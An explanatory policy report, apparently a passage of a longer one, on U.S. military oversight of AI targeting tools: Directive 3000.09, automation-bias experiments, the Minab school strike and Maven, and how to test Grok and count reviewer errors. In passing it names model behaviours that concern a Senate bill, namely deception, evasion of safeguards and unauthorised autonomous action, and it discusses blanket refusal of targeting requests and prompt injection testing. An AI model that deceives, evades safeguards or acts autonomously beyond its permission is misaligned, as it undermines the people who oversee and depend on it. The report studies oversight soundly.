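In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon answered worries about software by placing responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It also said that a human operator had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

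The directive requires less than that. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement but not manual control. On this reading, a person could assess an area and then launch a weapon that chooses its own targets there.

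Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain it in an unclassified document.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so most of these rules probably don't apply to Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department would need to update its definitions to treat the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system. Even a weapon whose software finds and prioritises targets counts as only semi-autonomous, and skips the senior review, if an operator makes the selection. The directive therefore doesn't specify how carefully an officer must check a list of targets that a chat model helped to rank.

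The directive supports the concern about refusals on one point. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims, and it expressly rejects lowering the risk by never attacking. A model that refused every targeting request would not meet that standard.

The deadline that President Trump's June order set for updating the directive passed in early September, and yearly reviews are to follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public since. Within days of the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced commanders' judgement. Outsiders may struggle to tell what any update changes,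 because the department is "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Experiments on automation bias

Human review works only if people check the advice they get, and automation bias makes them check it less. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

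Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied how a robot's opinion affected people's decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where it did, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

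None of the participants was a targeting officer, and they could not look at the marked pictures again. Deferring to another opinion is fairly reasonable when you have only your memory to rely on. An officer with the source material and enough time should do better, though the students in the flight simulator also had the evidence in front of them.

Knowledge of AI also affects how people treat its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse reviewers than no course, although the experiment didn't test courses.

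These experiments show that people miss a machine's errors. None of them compared a machine that flags its uncertainty with one that doesn't, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch if the model had been trained to do so.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on the primary school in Minab is the most closely reported failure of targeting review in the Iran war. The building had once been part of a naval base. By early 2016 a wall separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

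American records still classed the building as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a software tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the records.

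The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the Minab school strike, and officials blamed the error on old data. Just Security traces it specifically to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this had contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

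AI's role is less clear. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. But the officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described a common kind of human error. They said Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and did not directly create targets. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

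Bloomberg later gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's finding that the internal review listed several causes, including overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staffing cuts. The newsletter's headline goes further than that finding by naming only AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, and the inquiry was still unpublished.

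Several news organisations reported the outdated classification from their own sources, so it is well supported. The public record doesn't show whether Maven's software singled out the school or just passed on an old entry, whether Claude handled any information about the building, or how long anyone looked at the target before approving it. The competing accounts could all be true. People may have made the original mistake, software may have quickly added it to a list of recommended targets, and reviewers may have trusted the list. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old pictures with new ones.

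Claude was the chat model in Maven at the time of the strike, so the strike is not evidence about Grok. It does make it seem less likely that a model with good safety training would have saved the school by raising a doubt. If CNN's sources are right, the software was already displaying warnings, and people under pressure to move fast proceeded despite them.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These checks could catch another mistake like the one in Minab if the software compares recent pictures with old ones, but they would help little if it relies on the same outdated database as the reviewers.

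### Counting the errors that get through

This example uses invented figures to show how a reviewer's accuracy affects the number of errors that get through. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a day and four of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses two every five days, while one who catches 60% misses eight. One person reviewing all 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each.

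Now suppose the model flags half of its own errors, and the staff correct every one it flags. Let $N$ be the number of recommendations, $e$ the error rate, $c$ the share of errors the reviewer catches and $q$ the share of the reviewer's misses that the model flags. The number of errors that get through is

$$N\,e\,(1-c)(1-q).$$

If the model's flags are independent of what the reviewer misses, $q$ is 50% and the flags halve the remaining errors. If the model flags only errors that the reviewer would catch anyway, $q$ is zero and the flags add nothing.

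| Share of the reviewer's misses that the model flags | Errors a day, reviewer catches 90% | Errors a day, reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The value of $q$ depends on why the errors happen. A model might easily flag a contradiction between two reports that a tired officer overlooks, which would make $q$ high. But if the only available record lists a school as a naval building, the model and the officer will tend to make the same mistake. Safety training helps little in such a case, and the remedy is a second source of information.

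Flags can also make a reviewer less careful. Suppose the officer comes to rely on them and catches only 60% of the errors that the model doesn't flag, instead of 90%. The model flags two of the day's four errors, and the officer misses 40% of the other two, so an average of 0.8 errors get through. That is twice as many as the careful officer let through without flags. The students in Skitka's experiment made this kind of mistake when their aid failed to report an event.

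If a model flagged too many correct recommendations, officers would soon learn to click past its warnings. If it flagged 10% of the 196 correct recommendations and two of the wrong ones, the officer would see about 22 flags a day, and only one in 11 would point to a real error. A developer therefore has to train the model to warn selectively, which is harder than training it to warn often.

### What the Pentagon has to test

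The department could measure all these quantities but has disclosed little about its tests of chat models. It appears to have published no results from the security testing of ChatGPT that Tucker reported or from any tests of Grok, which Warren asked about in March.

The 2026 defence act told the department to set up a team to assess its AI models, Basumallik and colleagues explain. The team must finish a standard assessment method by June 2027, and the department must use it on its major AI systems by January 2028. Grok was already in use in Maven by June 2026, so it could run there for 19 months before that deadline. Congress let the department decide what counts as a pass.

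Under the act, a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, and Maven very likely does too. But a specialised planning tool that serves a few dozen officers might not qualify, even if its errors could kill more people than an office chatbot's. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess such systems.

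Trump's June memorandum also calls for security and reliability tests, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. But the memorandum orders the department to revise its purchasing rules within 120 days so it can bring in the most advanced models quickly.

The department's 30-day target for putting new models into use leaves little time to show that errors are rare. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 realistic cases with known answers and no failures. That is 100 cases a day for 30 days, and testers must repeat the work for each new model. Automated tests can run the cases quickly, but someone has to establish the right answers first, and tests with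 human reviewers take much longer.

The independent test office will have less money for such work if Congress accepts the Pentagon's latest budget request, which would cut the office's budget by two thirds, on top of Hegseth's earlier staff cuts (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

Some in Congress want to move the other way. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would have the test office check that the weapons and military AI it covers work against an enemy who adapts. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop these systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would have made it much easier to establish what Maven did before the Minab strike. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less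 specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would become law.

The text of another U.S. Senate bill lists model behaviour that should cause concern, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. In most of these cases, the model does more than its users want. Grok's critics worry at least as much about a model that does what its user wants when it should have asked a question.

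### From the public model to the government version

Nearly all the published evidence comes from public models, and it may not hold for the versions the government runs. The vendor may have retrained the model, the department may turn off its reasoning for speed, and military prompts differ from ordinary chat. Any of these can change how a model behaves.

The government may also run a different release from the one outsiders tested. The General Services Administration approves models by family, and its AI chief spoke of evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. But releases within a family can differ greatly, as Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 did in xAI's prompt injection tests.

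These differences could make a government version better or worse than the public one. The department could find out by giving both versions the same questions and counting the ones they handle differently. Suppose the government version complies with $b$ requests that the public version refuses and refuses $c$ requests that the public version carries out. If the two versions were equally willing to comply, then

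$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would usually lie between −2 and 2. With 40 differences in one direction and 20 in the other, $z$ is about 2.6, which chance alone would rarely produce. Testers would need to do this separately for lawful and unlawful requests, because a rise in compliance is welcome for the lawful ones and dangerous for the others. The department could publish the two counts without revealing the questions or anything about how it uses the model, and outsiders would then know how far to trust tests of the public Grok.
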